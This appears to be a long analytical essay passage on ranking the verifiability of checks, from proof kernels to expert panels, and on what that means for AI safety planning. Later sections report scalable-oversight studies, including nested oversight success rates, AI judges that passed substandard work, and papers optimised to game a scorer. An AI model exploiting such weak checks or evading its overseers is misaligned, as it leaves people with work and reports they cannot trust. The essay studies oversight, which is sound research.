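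Rubrics can help AI judges too. *SAGE* (2026) reports over 94% agreement between AI evaluators that used a structured scheme to judge literature, but leaves open whether models from different families would agree as closely. Zhao and colleagues had an AI system search for criteria that predict a paper's first-year citations. The resulting rubric has more than 60 items, including whether the problem is clear and timely. Its predictions had 19.6% less error than those of the next best method.

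The main objection to a rubric is that it replaces the judgment with the criteria someone managed to write down. Some of the agreement it produces comes from fixing the weights in advance. If the two reviewers of papers A and B had to give rigour and originality equal weight, both would score A higher, by 6.5 to 6.0. Their dispute would disappear from the scores only because whoever wrote the rubric had settled it by choosing the weights.

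Zhao and colleagues then optimized papers for the rubric. One AI system rewrote the papers, another scored each version, and the search continued from the versions with the highest scores. The rewriter was told not to change any results, so the rise in predicted impact came from presentation alone. Human experts preferred the revised papers 79% of the time, so the writing probably did improve. But a conference that selected papers by this score would reward authors for running the same search, which leaves the science unchanged.

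In the fiction study, the AI models that worked from a description of an author's style and 20 sample passages did badly with expert readers, while the model trained on the author's complete works did well. This suggests that the experts responded partly to qualities that were in the books but not in the description. People can add criteria to a rubric when they find such a gap, but somebody first has to read the work and notice that the score is wrong.

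### Scores for readers, committees and AI reviewers

The scale again runs from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). The reader judges whether a short story is good, and the committee and the AI reviewer judge whether a paper deserves acceptance.

| Dimension | One general reader | Expert committee | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Coverage | 3 | 3 | 2 |
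| Delay | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Checking cost | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Agreement | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Openness | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The reader's scores of 1 for soundness and completeness are a convention. Both properties presuppose a right answer, so those cells could reasonably be left blank. The scores for the committee and the AI reviewer use another committee's decision as a stand-in for the right answer. The committee gets 1 for completeness because it rejects about half of the papers that another committee would accept, and the AI reviewer gets 1 for soundness because it accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejected.

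## Comparing the cases: how far one ordering fits

The ratings so far compare checks only within a domain. The table below compares seven checks across the five domains. A high rating for delay means a short wait, and a high rating for cost means a low cost.

| Check | Soundness | Completeness | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Agreement | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel check of a proof | High | High | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
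| Reading a formal statement | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Chess result | High | High | Low | High | High | High | High |
| Judgment of a move | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Resolved forecast | High | High | Low | Low | High | High | High |
| Test suite | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Expert panel | Medium | Low | High | High | Low | Medium | Low |

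Some rows could cover several cases, so this comparison uses a specific case for each. The formal statement is one that introduces new definitions, like OpenAI's on Connes's conjecture, because few are as easy to read as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A chess engine judges the move, the forecast concerns an event a year away, and the panel is a conference committee deciding whether to accept a paper.

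A kernel, a chess result and a resolved forecast are highly sound and complete because they go wrong only in rare cases, such as a bug that several kernels share or a badly worded forecasting question. Specialists can miss a slip in a definition or object to a harmless one, and engines misjudge some fortresses, so both get a medium rating. A test suite tries few of the possible inputs, which makes it unsound, and some suites reject valid work. Panels are fairly good at spotting weak papers, but they reject about half of the papers that another panel would accept.

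Only the panel has high coverage, since reviewers can consider anything in a paper. The kernel checks every step of a proof but not why the theorem holds. The engine can assess any position, but by only one standard of what makes it good, and tests examine behaviour but not style. The other three checks each settle one narrow fact.

A forecast has to wait for its event, and a specialist may need days to certify a statement. The other checks need only hours of work. A conference takes months to announce its decisions, but much of that time is spent assigning papers and waiting for replies, so the panel still gets a high rating for delay. The panel is the most expensive check because every paper needs several experts. A specialist's time might cost as much, but swapping those two cost ratings would not change any of the counts below. Engines sometimes disagree, and panels often do. The medium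 rating for agreement on formal statements is a guess, because no specialist has given a public verdict on the Connes statement. Four of the checks are open to anyone with the rules, a laptop, a newspaper or the code. The kernel needs a large computer for the biggest proofs, and few people are qualified to read a difficult statement or sit on a panel.

### Four ordered pairs and seventeen crossing pairs

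The seven checks make 21 pairs, and one check dominates the other in four of them. The kernel, the chess result and the engine each dominate reading a formal statement, and the chess result dominates the resolved forecast. These four orderings hold for any positive weights. In the other 17 pairs, each check is better than the other on at least one criterion, so their order depends on the weights.

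Even the four dominated pairs are not all secure, because three grades are too coarse to separate similar checks. Finer grades could break ties in either direction, so they could turn a dominated pair into a crossing one, but never the reverse. The chess result and the forecast tie on six of the seven dimensions, so a small difference on any of those six could make that pair cross. The kernel beats the reading of a statement on all seven, so that ordering would survive finer grades. That pair is also the only one of the four that compares two checks in the same domain.

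The test suite and the forecast, which already crossed on soundness and speed alone, differ on four of the seven dimensions. Scoring low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3, the test suite ranks higher when

*w*(coverage) + 2*w*(delay) > *w*(completeness) + 2*w*(soundness).

Five of the seven checks, all except the forecast and the formal statement, can rank first under some set of positive weights. Four of the seven can rank last. The test suite and the panel can do either. The test suite ranks first if coverage, agreement and openness get most of the weight, and last if soundness does.

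Most of the crossings come from two dimensions, openness and coverage. If we leave out openness, which a developer who already has a working checker can ignore, the kernel dominates every check except the panel, and the number of ordered pairs rises from four to eight. If we also leave out coverage, 12 pairs are ordered, the kernel ties with the chess result, and only eight pairs cross. Coverage causes crossings because it tends to be low where the other dimensions in this table are high. A narrow question, such as who won a chess game, is easy to settle reliably but leaves out most of what people want to know.

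### Why an ordering can always be produced

All seven checks can still be ranked despite the 17 crossings. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that any partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unordered, can be extended to a full ordering without changing the order of any pair already ranked.

For a finite set, we can build the list by repeatedly adding any check that no other remaining check dominates. Such a check always exists. Otherwise we could keep moving from each check to one that dominates it, and because the set is finite, we would eventually revisit a check. That check would then dominate itself, which is impossible. Szpilrajn's theorem covers infinite sets as well.

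Of the 5,040 ways to order the seven checks, 756 respect the four dominances. Each is a complete ranking of verifiability, and they agree on little else. Ranking the domains from proof to judgment therefore doesn't show that they have a natural order, because some complete ranking would exist whatever the facts were. Anyone who proposes such a ranking needs to justify choosing it over the other 755, and if they use a single index, that means justifying the weights.

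### Three purposes, three rankings

People rank checks such as a chess result and a test suite to decide things like where AI will improve fastest or whose results to rely on, not to choose between them for the same job. The purpose of the ranking can justify the weights. The weights below are one reasonable choice for each of three purposes, and each row adds up to 10.

| Purpose | Soundness | Completeness | Coverage | Delay | Cost | Agreement | Openness |
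|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trusting output from an optimizing producer | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settling a public dispute | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

A developer who trains a model needs millions of quick, cheap verdicts and can tolerate some wrong ones. Someone who relies on an optimizing producer's output needs a check that the producer can't get around, and will pay and wait for it. In a public dispute, people on both sides must be able to run the check and accept the same answer. The next table shows each check's rank for each purpose, with its score in brackets.

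| Check | Training | Trusting | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel check of a proof | 1 (29) | 1 (28) | 3 (27) |
| Chess result | 2 (28) | 2 (26) | 1 (30) |
| Judgment of a move | 3 (26) | 5 (21) | 5 (24) |
| Test suite | 4 (24) | 7 (14) | 4 (26) |
| Resolved forecast | 5 (22) | 3 (24) | 2 (28) |
| Expert panel | 6 (20) | 4 (23) | 6 (18) |
| Reading a formal statement | 7 (19) | 6 (18) | 7 (17) |

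The test suite is a decent training signal but the worst of the seven for judging a producer that searches for ways to pass. The forecast rises from fifth for training to second for disputes because its only serious weakness is the wait for the outcome. The kernel drops to third for disputes because most people can't run it on a large proof.

Other weights would change the details. A developer worried about models learning to cheat would give soundness a weight above 2, which would bring the training ranking closer to the trust ranking. Adding the scores may also be wrong when a producer is optimizing, since speed can't make up for a check that anyone can fool.

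### Arrow's theorem and neutral rules

It is unclear whether a neutral rule could combine the dimensions without anyone choosing weights. Philosophers of science have argued about a very similar question, how to choose between theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by shared criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and scope, but may weigh them differently and so rationally prefer different theories. He concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing a theory.

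Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, pointed out that this problem has the same form as an election. Each criterion ranks the theories, as a voter ranks candidates, and a rule has to turn all those rankings into one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no such rule can meet four conditions that seem reasonable. Applied to checks and their dimensions, they are:

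- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.
- If one check is better than another on every dimension, the rule ranks it higher.
- The order of two checks depends only on how the dimensions rank those two, and not on any other check.
- No single dimension always gets its way, whatever the other dimensions show.

Arrow's theorem is more worrying than Kuhn's claim because it implies that no rule is acceptable, whereas Kuhn thought there were many acceptable rules and no way to choose between them.

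Majority voting on the seven checks is a natural rule that doesn't produce an ordering. The forecast beats the engine on three checks and loses on two, so it ranks higher. The engine and the test suite tie with one win each, and the test suite and the forecast tie with two each. In an ordering, those two ties would make the engine and the forecast equal, but the forecast ranks higher.

### Rigid criteria

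One way out is to reject the condition that the rule must work for every possible set of rankings. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau 2013) argues that this condition is inappropriate for choosing theories. Morreau later developed the point with the idea of a "rigid" criterion, one whose ranking of the theories could not have been different. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it is necessarily simpler, because its simplicity is part of what makes it that theory. A rule for comparing the two therefore never has to deal with a case in which Ptolemy's is simpler. Accuracy is not rigid, because other observations might have favoured the other theory.

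Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepted much of this but replied that Arrow's theorem doesn't need every possible set of rankings, because later mathematicians had shown that many smaller collections lead to the same impossibility. Nobody had proved whether the collection left by one rigid and one flexible criterion was among them. The economist John Weymark settled the special case in which neither criterion has ties. There, a rule can meet the remaining three conditions, but among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides at least one pair. Morreau had also noted that some versions of the theorem need only a sufficiently "rich" variety of rankings, which even his simplified model of science contains.

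Morreau's reply helps little with verifiability because few of the ratings are rigid. Some are, since a forecast about next year will always take longer to settle than a finished chess game. But a century ago judging a chess move took a strong player, and now a free program does it better in a second. Lean's checkers became sounder when programmers proved some of them correct, and SWE-bench's tests turned out to be worse than people had thought. A rule for ranking checks has to allow for such changes in the ratings.

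### Comparable scores

The other way out is to use more information. Arrow's voters submit only rankings, which don't show how strongly they prefer one candidate to another and can't be compared between voters. The economist Amartya Sen showed that rules meeting all four conditions exist if voters submit scores and those scores can be meaningfully compared between voters to at least some extent. Scores that can't be compared between voters are not enough, even if they are more detailed.

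If the grades in the table are worth 1, 2 and 3, with equal weights, the forecast, the test suite and the engine each total 17. If the grades are worth 1, 2 and 5, the forecast gets 27, the test suite 25 and the engine 23. If they are worth 1, 4 and 5, the order reverses, with the engine at 31, the test suite at 29 and the forecast at 27, although no check's grade has changed. The grades give an order but not the spacing between them, so adding them up requires information they don't contain.

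*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a solution that suits grades like these. If judges use the same few words for every criterion, so that "medium" on soundness is as good as "medium" on cost, the grades are comparable across criteria. One could then rank checks by their worst grade, without deciding how far apart the grades are. The kernel and the engine would rank highest because they are the only checks with no low grade.

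But ranking by the median of the seven grades is just as easy to state. The kernel, chess result, forecast and test suite would then tie for first with a median of "high", and the engine would rank below them. Comparable grades therefore avoid Arrow's impossibility result but leave several rules to choose from.

Some dimensions of verifiability have real units, which helps more. We can measure delay in hours, checking cost in dollars, soundness as the share of wrong outputs that a check accepts, and openness as the number of people able to run it. Okasha notes that quantities with a natural zero and no negative values allow enough comparison to escape the theorem, even if each has its own units. We can compare percentage changes across them, as when one check costs 10% more than another but makes half as many errors.

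Such quantities have to be multiplied, not added. Suppose check A costs $10 and takes 2 hours, and check B costs $40 and takes 1 hour. Adding dollars to hours gives 12 for A and 41 for B, so A looks better. With time in minutes, the sums are 130 and 100, so B looks better. The products are 20 and 40 in hours and 1,200 and 2,400 in minutes, so A is better either way. Each quantity can be weighted by raising it to a power, so that some count for more than others.

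In his *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga doubts that scientific criteria are comparable often enough for this to help. Okasha agrees that they sometimes aren't comparable, and thinks he and Stegenga differ mostly in emphasis. Boyer-Kassem (2026) recounts in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* that philosophers still debate whether elections are a good model for choosing theories at all.

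The reply that applies to verifiability is that scores on different dimensions can be compared, except for coverage. Nobody has a unit for coverage, because it depends on what people care about, so Stegenga's doubt is justified there. The other dimensions can be weighed against each other for a given purpose. A developer can estimate how much an hour's delay or a wrongly accepted answer reduces the model's final performance, and convert both into money. An auditor can do the same with different losses, and will weigh the dimensions differently.

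Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent us from combining the dimensions, but many ways of combining them are acceptable. This leads back to Kuhn, as Okasha says it does for scientific theories. But someone ranking checks often has a purpose that settles the weights, while scientists choosing a theory may not agree on one.

### Evidence for one scale

One could reasonably object that all this matters little if the dimensions usually correlate. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings of work tasks suggest that they do, since one weighted combination captured 69% of the variation. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a much larger Stanford study by Spangher, Huang and colleagues (October 2026), also suggests this.

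Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million real judgments on them, such as whether maintainers merged a code change, whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes a joke received. They divided this collection, CreativePreferences, into 42 prediction tasks spanning mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humor. For each task they wanted to know how much of people's preferences a program could predict, how much a written list of criteria could add, and how much neither could capture.

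They trained three kinds of model. One saw only the results of programs run on each text. Another also saw scores that a language model had given the text on written criteria. The third read the text itself as well. They measured each model by the chance that it would rate a preferred text above one that people had passed over, so guessing scores 0.5. On upvotes for short stories on Reddit, the model with criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The share of predictable preference that people could put into words was therefore

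(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%.

This share would be too low if the researchers had missed some good criteria. They estimated what was missing with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. The larger the share of new species in the latest catch, the more species remain undiscovered. Suppose the last round of searching improved the score by 0.01 and a quarter of its proposals were new. The undiscovered criteria would then add at most about 0.01 × 0.25/0.75, or 0.003. The researchers also removed misleading clues, such as signs of when someone posted a text.

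Tasks whose preferences were harder to put into words were also harder for programs to predict, with a correlation of 0.63. Humor was the exception, as its preferences were apparently easier to explain than to detect with a program. Written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes, but programs could reproduce only 34% of what the criteria captured in humor, the lowest share of any domain.

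### What the correlation measures

A correlation of 0.63 means that the two rankings of tasks share about 40% of their variation, which is a real tendency but leaves a lot of room for exceptions. Part of the correlation may also come from how the shares are measured. The model with criteria is also given the programs' results, so if both shares are measured against the full model's score, a task can't have a large verifiable share and a small articulable one.

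The bigger difficulty is what "verifiable" means in the study. A program counts as a verifier if it always gives the same result for the same text, whether it runs a project's tests or measures the text's length. A language model wrote the programs. The most useful ones for code ran tests, while the leading one for fiction measured paragraph breaks and how quickly verbs accumulated, as a proxy for the shape of the plot. It could predict votes a little, but it doesn't verify that a story is good.

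Even a program that checks correctness may not predict preferences. Spangher and colleagues tested programs that checked formulas and proofs in answers on a mathematics website. These programs scored at most 0.55 at predicting which answer the asker would accept, barely better than guessing, while written criteria scored about 0.65. Askers may have cared more about clarity than correctness, or most of the answers may have been correct.

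The study is therefore mainly evidence about coverage, since it measures how much of people's preferences a program can detect. It doesn't measure how often a program accepts bad work, how long the answer takes or who can run the check. It supports the idea that people can specify more of what makes work good in some domains than in others, but it gives little support to a single scale for all seven dimensions.

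Its figures also vary a great deal within domains, so the kind of decision seems to matter as well as the kind of work. In fiction, written criteria explained everything that the full model could predict about editors' best-of lists, but only 57% of what it could predict about crowd votes on stories. In coding, the share of predictable preference that written criteria missed ranged from 8% to 28%, depending on the task. Overall, this gap tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment (a correlation of 0.46).

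### Ranking by the source of the standard

Another defence of a single scale is that most of the dimensions are secondary. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that trust in a check depends above all on where its standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. Yin's "Verification Autonomy Levels" rank checks of AI output on this axis.

| Level | Source of the standard | What a pass guarantees |
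|---|---|---|
| L0 | The AI model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem | The output fits the rules |
| L2 | Independent facts, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A property that a program can fully decide | No answer is missing, for that property |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | No answer is missing, for that class |
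| L5 | A check for every property | Impossible |

The step from L2 to L3 is the important one. In one of Yin's experiments, an AI system gave only *a* = 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it worked but could not reveal the missing 0. Solving the equation by program and comparing the two sets of answers would reveal it. Yin calls this property completeness, but in terms of the seven dimensions it is closer to coverage, because the substitution didn't check whether any solutions were missing.

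Yin's axis usefully separates checks that look alike. He puts a second language model that grades the first at L0, though it may seem independent, because the two are likely to make the same mistakes. In Arrow's terms, Yin lets one criterion dictate the ranking, which is defensible for someone who has to decide whether to trust an optimizing producer. Okasha considers a similar view about science, that fit with the data always comes first and simplicity only breaks ties. He objects that such a rule also needs an order for all the remaining criteria, and that data contain errors, so the theory that fits them best is not always the best theory.

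The levels have the same two weaknesses. They don't separate checks at the same level, though a user might wait a year for an election and a second for a known answer. They also don't measure accuracy. Yin acknowledges that an L2 check can be right more often than an L3 one. On 20 mathematics problems, his system of checks got between 13 and 16 right in three runs, while the language model alone got all 20 right each time.

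Agreeing on a check's level is also hard. Four AI raters, working separately from the same instructions, agreed fairly well with one another (kappa of 0.77–0.84), but each agreed less well with Yin's own ratings (0.43–0.55). No independent human has rated the checks.

Yin assigns a level to each component and each claim, not to a whole system, so the same system can be at L4 for "this theorem is proved" and at L0 for "this answers the question". He uses a single scale but doesn't rank domains on it.

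### A claim together with its check

The ratings also suggest ranking individual checks rather than domains. Each of the five domains has scores for three checks, and 11 of the 15 pairs within domains cross. In the table of seven checks, 16 of the 19 pairs from different domains cross. Two checks from the same domain are almost as likely to cross as two from different domains, so knowing a check's domain does little to determine its rank. With equal weights, formal proof has checks at both ends of the table, with the kernel tied for first and reading a difficult statement last.

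Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, list five domains in a table of "Level of Domain Verifiability". The entries are kinds of check, such as symbolic checking for mathematics, running the code for programming and a solver for engineering, and nothing in them makes one level higher than the next. Giannone and colleagues also concede that the programs that check structured fields can be so fragile and slow that even those fields are hard to verify on a large scale.

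Mathematicians need finer distinctions too. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI and formal proof, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) separate four kinds of success: solving a benchmark problem, getting a contribution into a shared library, completing a large formalization and establishing a new result. They argue that these are not steps on one scale, because each needs different evidence. The evidence needed for a new result includes whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, who contributed what, and whether the result is original and important.

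In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) rank mathematical evidence on a "trust spectrum" that runs from numerical tests through computer algebra to machine-checked proof. This is a sensible ordering by soundness, but their results show that it doesn't hold on other dimensions. They asked three AI models to grade entries in a contest of research problems and compared the grades with experts' grades. The models agreed with the experts on 66.2% of the written proofs but only 54.2% of the supporting code, which included Lean files. When the models worked from structured summaries, agreement was 63.3% for both. Lean is stronger evidence for a theorem than a written proof, but the AI graders were no better at judging whether a contestant's code established the result.

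If we rate each claim together with its check, "mathematics is verifiable" becomes several entries that can have different ratings: a kernel accepted this proof, the formal statement expresses the conjecture, and a lemma in the accompanying paper is correct. This list is longer than a ranking of five domains, but a person can test each entry.

It also makes some rankings easier to defend, because the checks being compared all test the same claim. For the claim that a compiled program does what its source code specifies, the ratings above put CompCert's proof well ahead of a test suite on soundness, level with it on speed, and behind it only on openness. A buyer who can obtain the compiler and read its theorem can therefore rank the proof first without choosing weights.

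## What a single spectrum gets right and wrong in AI safety strategy

People who plan for AI safety usually compare whole kinds of work rather than two checks of the same claim. They use the spectrum from proof to judgment to predict where AI will advance first, choose where to develop methods of supervision, decide which work to hand over to AI, and plan how AI might do safety research.

### Predicting where AI will advance first

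Wei used his verifier's law to forecast that AI would, within a few years, solve any solvable problem that has all five of his properties. Events since July 2025 have fit that forecast. The best score on FrontierMath rose from about 41% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and in November Alpöge released the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

Open-ended work has lagged, as the law predicts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, and graded the results by the standards staff have to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that call for judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of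 Epoch's house style. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither newer model met the employee standard either.

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) fits the law less well. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers' past work, such as floor plans, 3D models and animated advertisements. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI system gets the same brief and files as the professional, and human evaluators compare the two results. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

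The best system's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. The last column of the table converts these rates into average quality, assuming that the quality of a system's work, measured against the professional standard, follows a bell curve with a constant spread.

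| Date | Best automation rate | Average quality below the standard, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 1.00 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.22 |

On that assumption, a sixteenfold rise in the pass rate corresponds to a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations. That is a lot in thirteen months, but the early figures understated how close AI was to useful work. Some of the first gain also came from a better set-up. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and an AI critic that sent work back for revision.

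This fast progress on work that only people can judge need not contradict the law, because the projects are hard to check in just one or two respects. Evaluators need training and have to open many kinds of file, so each project takes a lot of work to judge. They don't have to wait for results, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also have the professional's version to compare against, which is a form of Wei's front-loading. The index therefore shows that laborious checking doesn't hold AI back much, but it contains no evidence about the effect of delayed results.

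Agreement between evaluators is harder to assess. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but they measured this when nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on about 95% of them (0.025² + 0.975²), so the figure doesn't show that evaluators could pick out the same successes. At a pass rate of 41.3%, random verdicts would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement would be strong evidence that they could.

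Defenders of the law can reasonably reply that skills carry over between tasks. Developers use automatic checks to train models to write code and operate software, and a model that has learned both will be better at drawing a floor plan. This is probably part of the explanation. But it makes the law less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster then also needs to know how far each skill carries over, which a task's own verifiability doesn't show.

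Some results on the index are still the opposite of what the law predicts. The Center for AI Safety lists transcribing music among the jobs that models still can't do, although a skilled professional does it quickly and a listener can check the transcription by playing it back against the recording. Digital art is among the jobs that models finish in minutes, even though clients' tastes differ.

Judged tasks also don't behave as one group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on two tests in which a judge evaluates the finished work. Yet human judges also decide the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as Opus 5.5. On AA-Briefcase, one of Mowshowitz's two tests, even the leader depends on the scoring method. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports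 that Opus 5.5 leads by 1,800 to 1,785 in head-to-head comparisons, while Fable 5.2 more often meets the written requirements. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons, so it may be chance, but a list of requirements and an overall impression cover different things.

A single scale of verifiability works well for forecasting AI progress on tasks that are strong on every dimension, which AI has solved quickly. For other tasks, a forecaster does better to ask which dimension is weak, because expensive verdicts have turned out to be a much lower barrier than many people expected.

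### Carrying oversight methods outward from mathematics

Researchers who study *scalable oversight* look for ways for a weaker supervisor, human or AI, to judge the work of a stronger system. Formal mathematics is a convenient place to start. Researchers can ask the supervisor whether a proof is correct without showing it the proof checker's result, then count its mistakes. Few other domains let them test a supervisor so easily against answers that are nearly certain. The plan is to perfect a method in mathematics and then extend it to progressively less verifiable domains.

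*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows both the appeal and the difficulty of a single spectrum. It proposes a way to compare models on mathematics that people can no longer mark. One model writes a question and answers it, and the other models look for faults in both. If the question survives, a second model answers it. The questioner either accepts that answer or points to a specific error, such as a counterexample to one of its lemmas. A panel of uninvolved models votes on the complaint, and if the vote is split, people decide. An answer counts as correct if no complaint against it succeeds.

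People therefore judge a single step rather than a 50-page proof. Across eight models, the resulting scores were stable when Marro and colleagues resampled the data, and they correlated well with scores on human-written tests. The rankings also held when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators.

Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a successful complaint shows an answer is wrong, while the lack of one shows only that the critics found nothing. The method is therefore only as reliable as its critics. It also needs a domain where wrong answers contain errors that someone can confirm from a short excerpt. Mathematics and programming mostly meet this condition, but matters of taste don't, because a critic can't produce a counterexample to the claim that a story is moving.

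Moving outward from formal proof, a different dimension gets worse at each step.

| Step | What gets worse | What the supervisor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof to proof in prose | Soundness and checking cost | A program that rejects every false step |
| Proof in prose to software | Coverage | An argument that deals with every case |
| Software to experimental research | Delay | A rerun that takes seconds |
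| Experimental research to strategy | Agreement | Errors that everyone recognises as errors |

Success at the first step shows that a method can work without a kernel, but not that it can work without quick results or agreement on what counts as a mistake. Each step needs its own experiment, and experiments that compare tasks directly suggest that results vary with the task.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), an early comparison from Google DeepMind, used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. In a debate, two stronger models argued for different answers in front of the judge. In a consultancy, one strong model argued for a single answer and the judge could question it. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant's answer was chosen at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when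 the question was about a text that only the debaters could read. Results were mixed on tasks without that information gap, including mathematics, code and logic.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight weakens as a system becomes stronger than its overseer. They had models play four games: Mafia (a party game in which some players hide their roles), debate, a search for flaws planted in code, and a simulated strategic crisis. For each game, they fitted a curve relating a model's general ability to its strength as the overseer or as the system being overseen. They then estimated the chance that nested oversight succeeds, where a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. The table gives this chance when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger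 of two chess players would expect to score about 91%.

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Strategic crisis | 9.4% |

Code came third among the four domains, though the usual ordering would put it first. The reason is probably that the overseer has to establish that a whole program is free of flaws, which is one of the hardest claims in programming to check. Each game defines success differently, so the percentages don't rank the domains, but they do show that a success rate from one game is a poor guide to another.

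A related hope is that models can learn from tasks that are easy to check and apply what they learn to tasks that are hard to check. Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained language models on easy questions, in some cases from third-grade science, and tested them on harder ones, up to college level. These models often did about as well as those trained on the hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied this idea to checking answers. They trained a scoring model on the easier levels of a set of competition problems, and it was good enough to improve another model's answers to the harder levels.

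These results about difficulty are encouraging, but to measure success, the researchers in both studies needed an answer key for the hard questions. Those questions took more skill to answer than the easy ones, but their key was just as sound, quick to use and uncontroversial. Neither study shows what happens when a hard task has no key.

In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary prose, and people disagreed about what this showed. Some took it as a sign that training now works on tasks that are hard to verify, because an expert may need hours to mark such a proof. Sceptics answered that anyone could in principle translate the proofs into a formal language and check them by program, so the model could have learned something close to formal checking. Each side was right about a different dimension of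 verifiability, since the proofs were slow to check but the standard for correctness was as firm as any. The result is good evidence that training can work when checking takes a lot of effort, but weak evidence about tasks on which experts disagree.

Defenders of the outward plan can concede all this and still start with mathematics as a filter, arguing that a method that fails under such good conditions is unlikely to work under worse ones. A reliable filter would save a lot of wasted effort, but Kenton and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this one. Debate did best where the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read, and it showed no clear advantage in mathematics, so a laboratory that tested debate only on mathematics might have abandoned it.

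### Deciding where to rely on AI

A manager or regulator could use the spectrum as a rule of thumb, letting AI work unsupervised on tasks above some point and requiring human review below it. This is sensible for tasks near either end, and for tasks where people can easily undo mistakes. Its weakness is that two checks with the same rank can fail in opposite ways.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index with an AI judge that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It tuned the judge's strictness until the judge passed about as much of four earlier models' work as people had (3.3%). The same judge then passed far too much of the work of two newer models.

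| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Smallest possible share of the judge's passes that people would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The true shares may be higher than those in the last column, which are calculated as if the judge passed everything that people passed. A client who accepted whatever the judge approved would have received substandard work more than half the time. Yet the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so a developer could use it with some confidence to tell which of two models is better. A single position on a scale can't show that the same check is good for comparing models but bad for deciding whether to accept their work.

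An architecture project shows how the judge went wrong. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and operating professional software is among the skills that current AI agents are weakest at.

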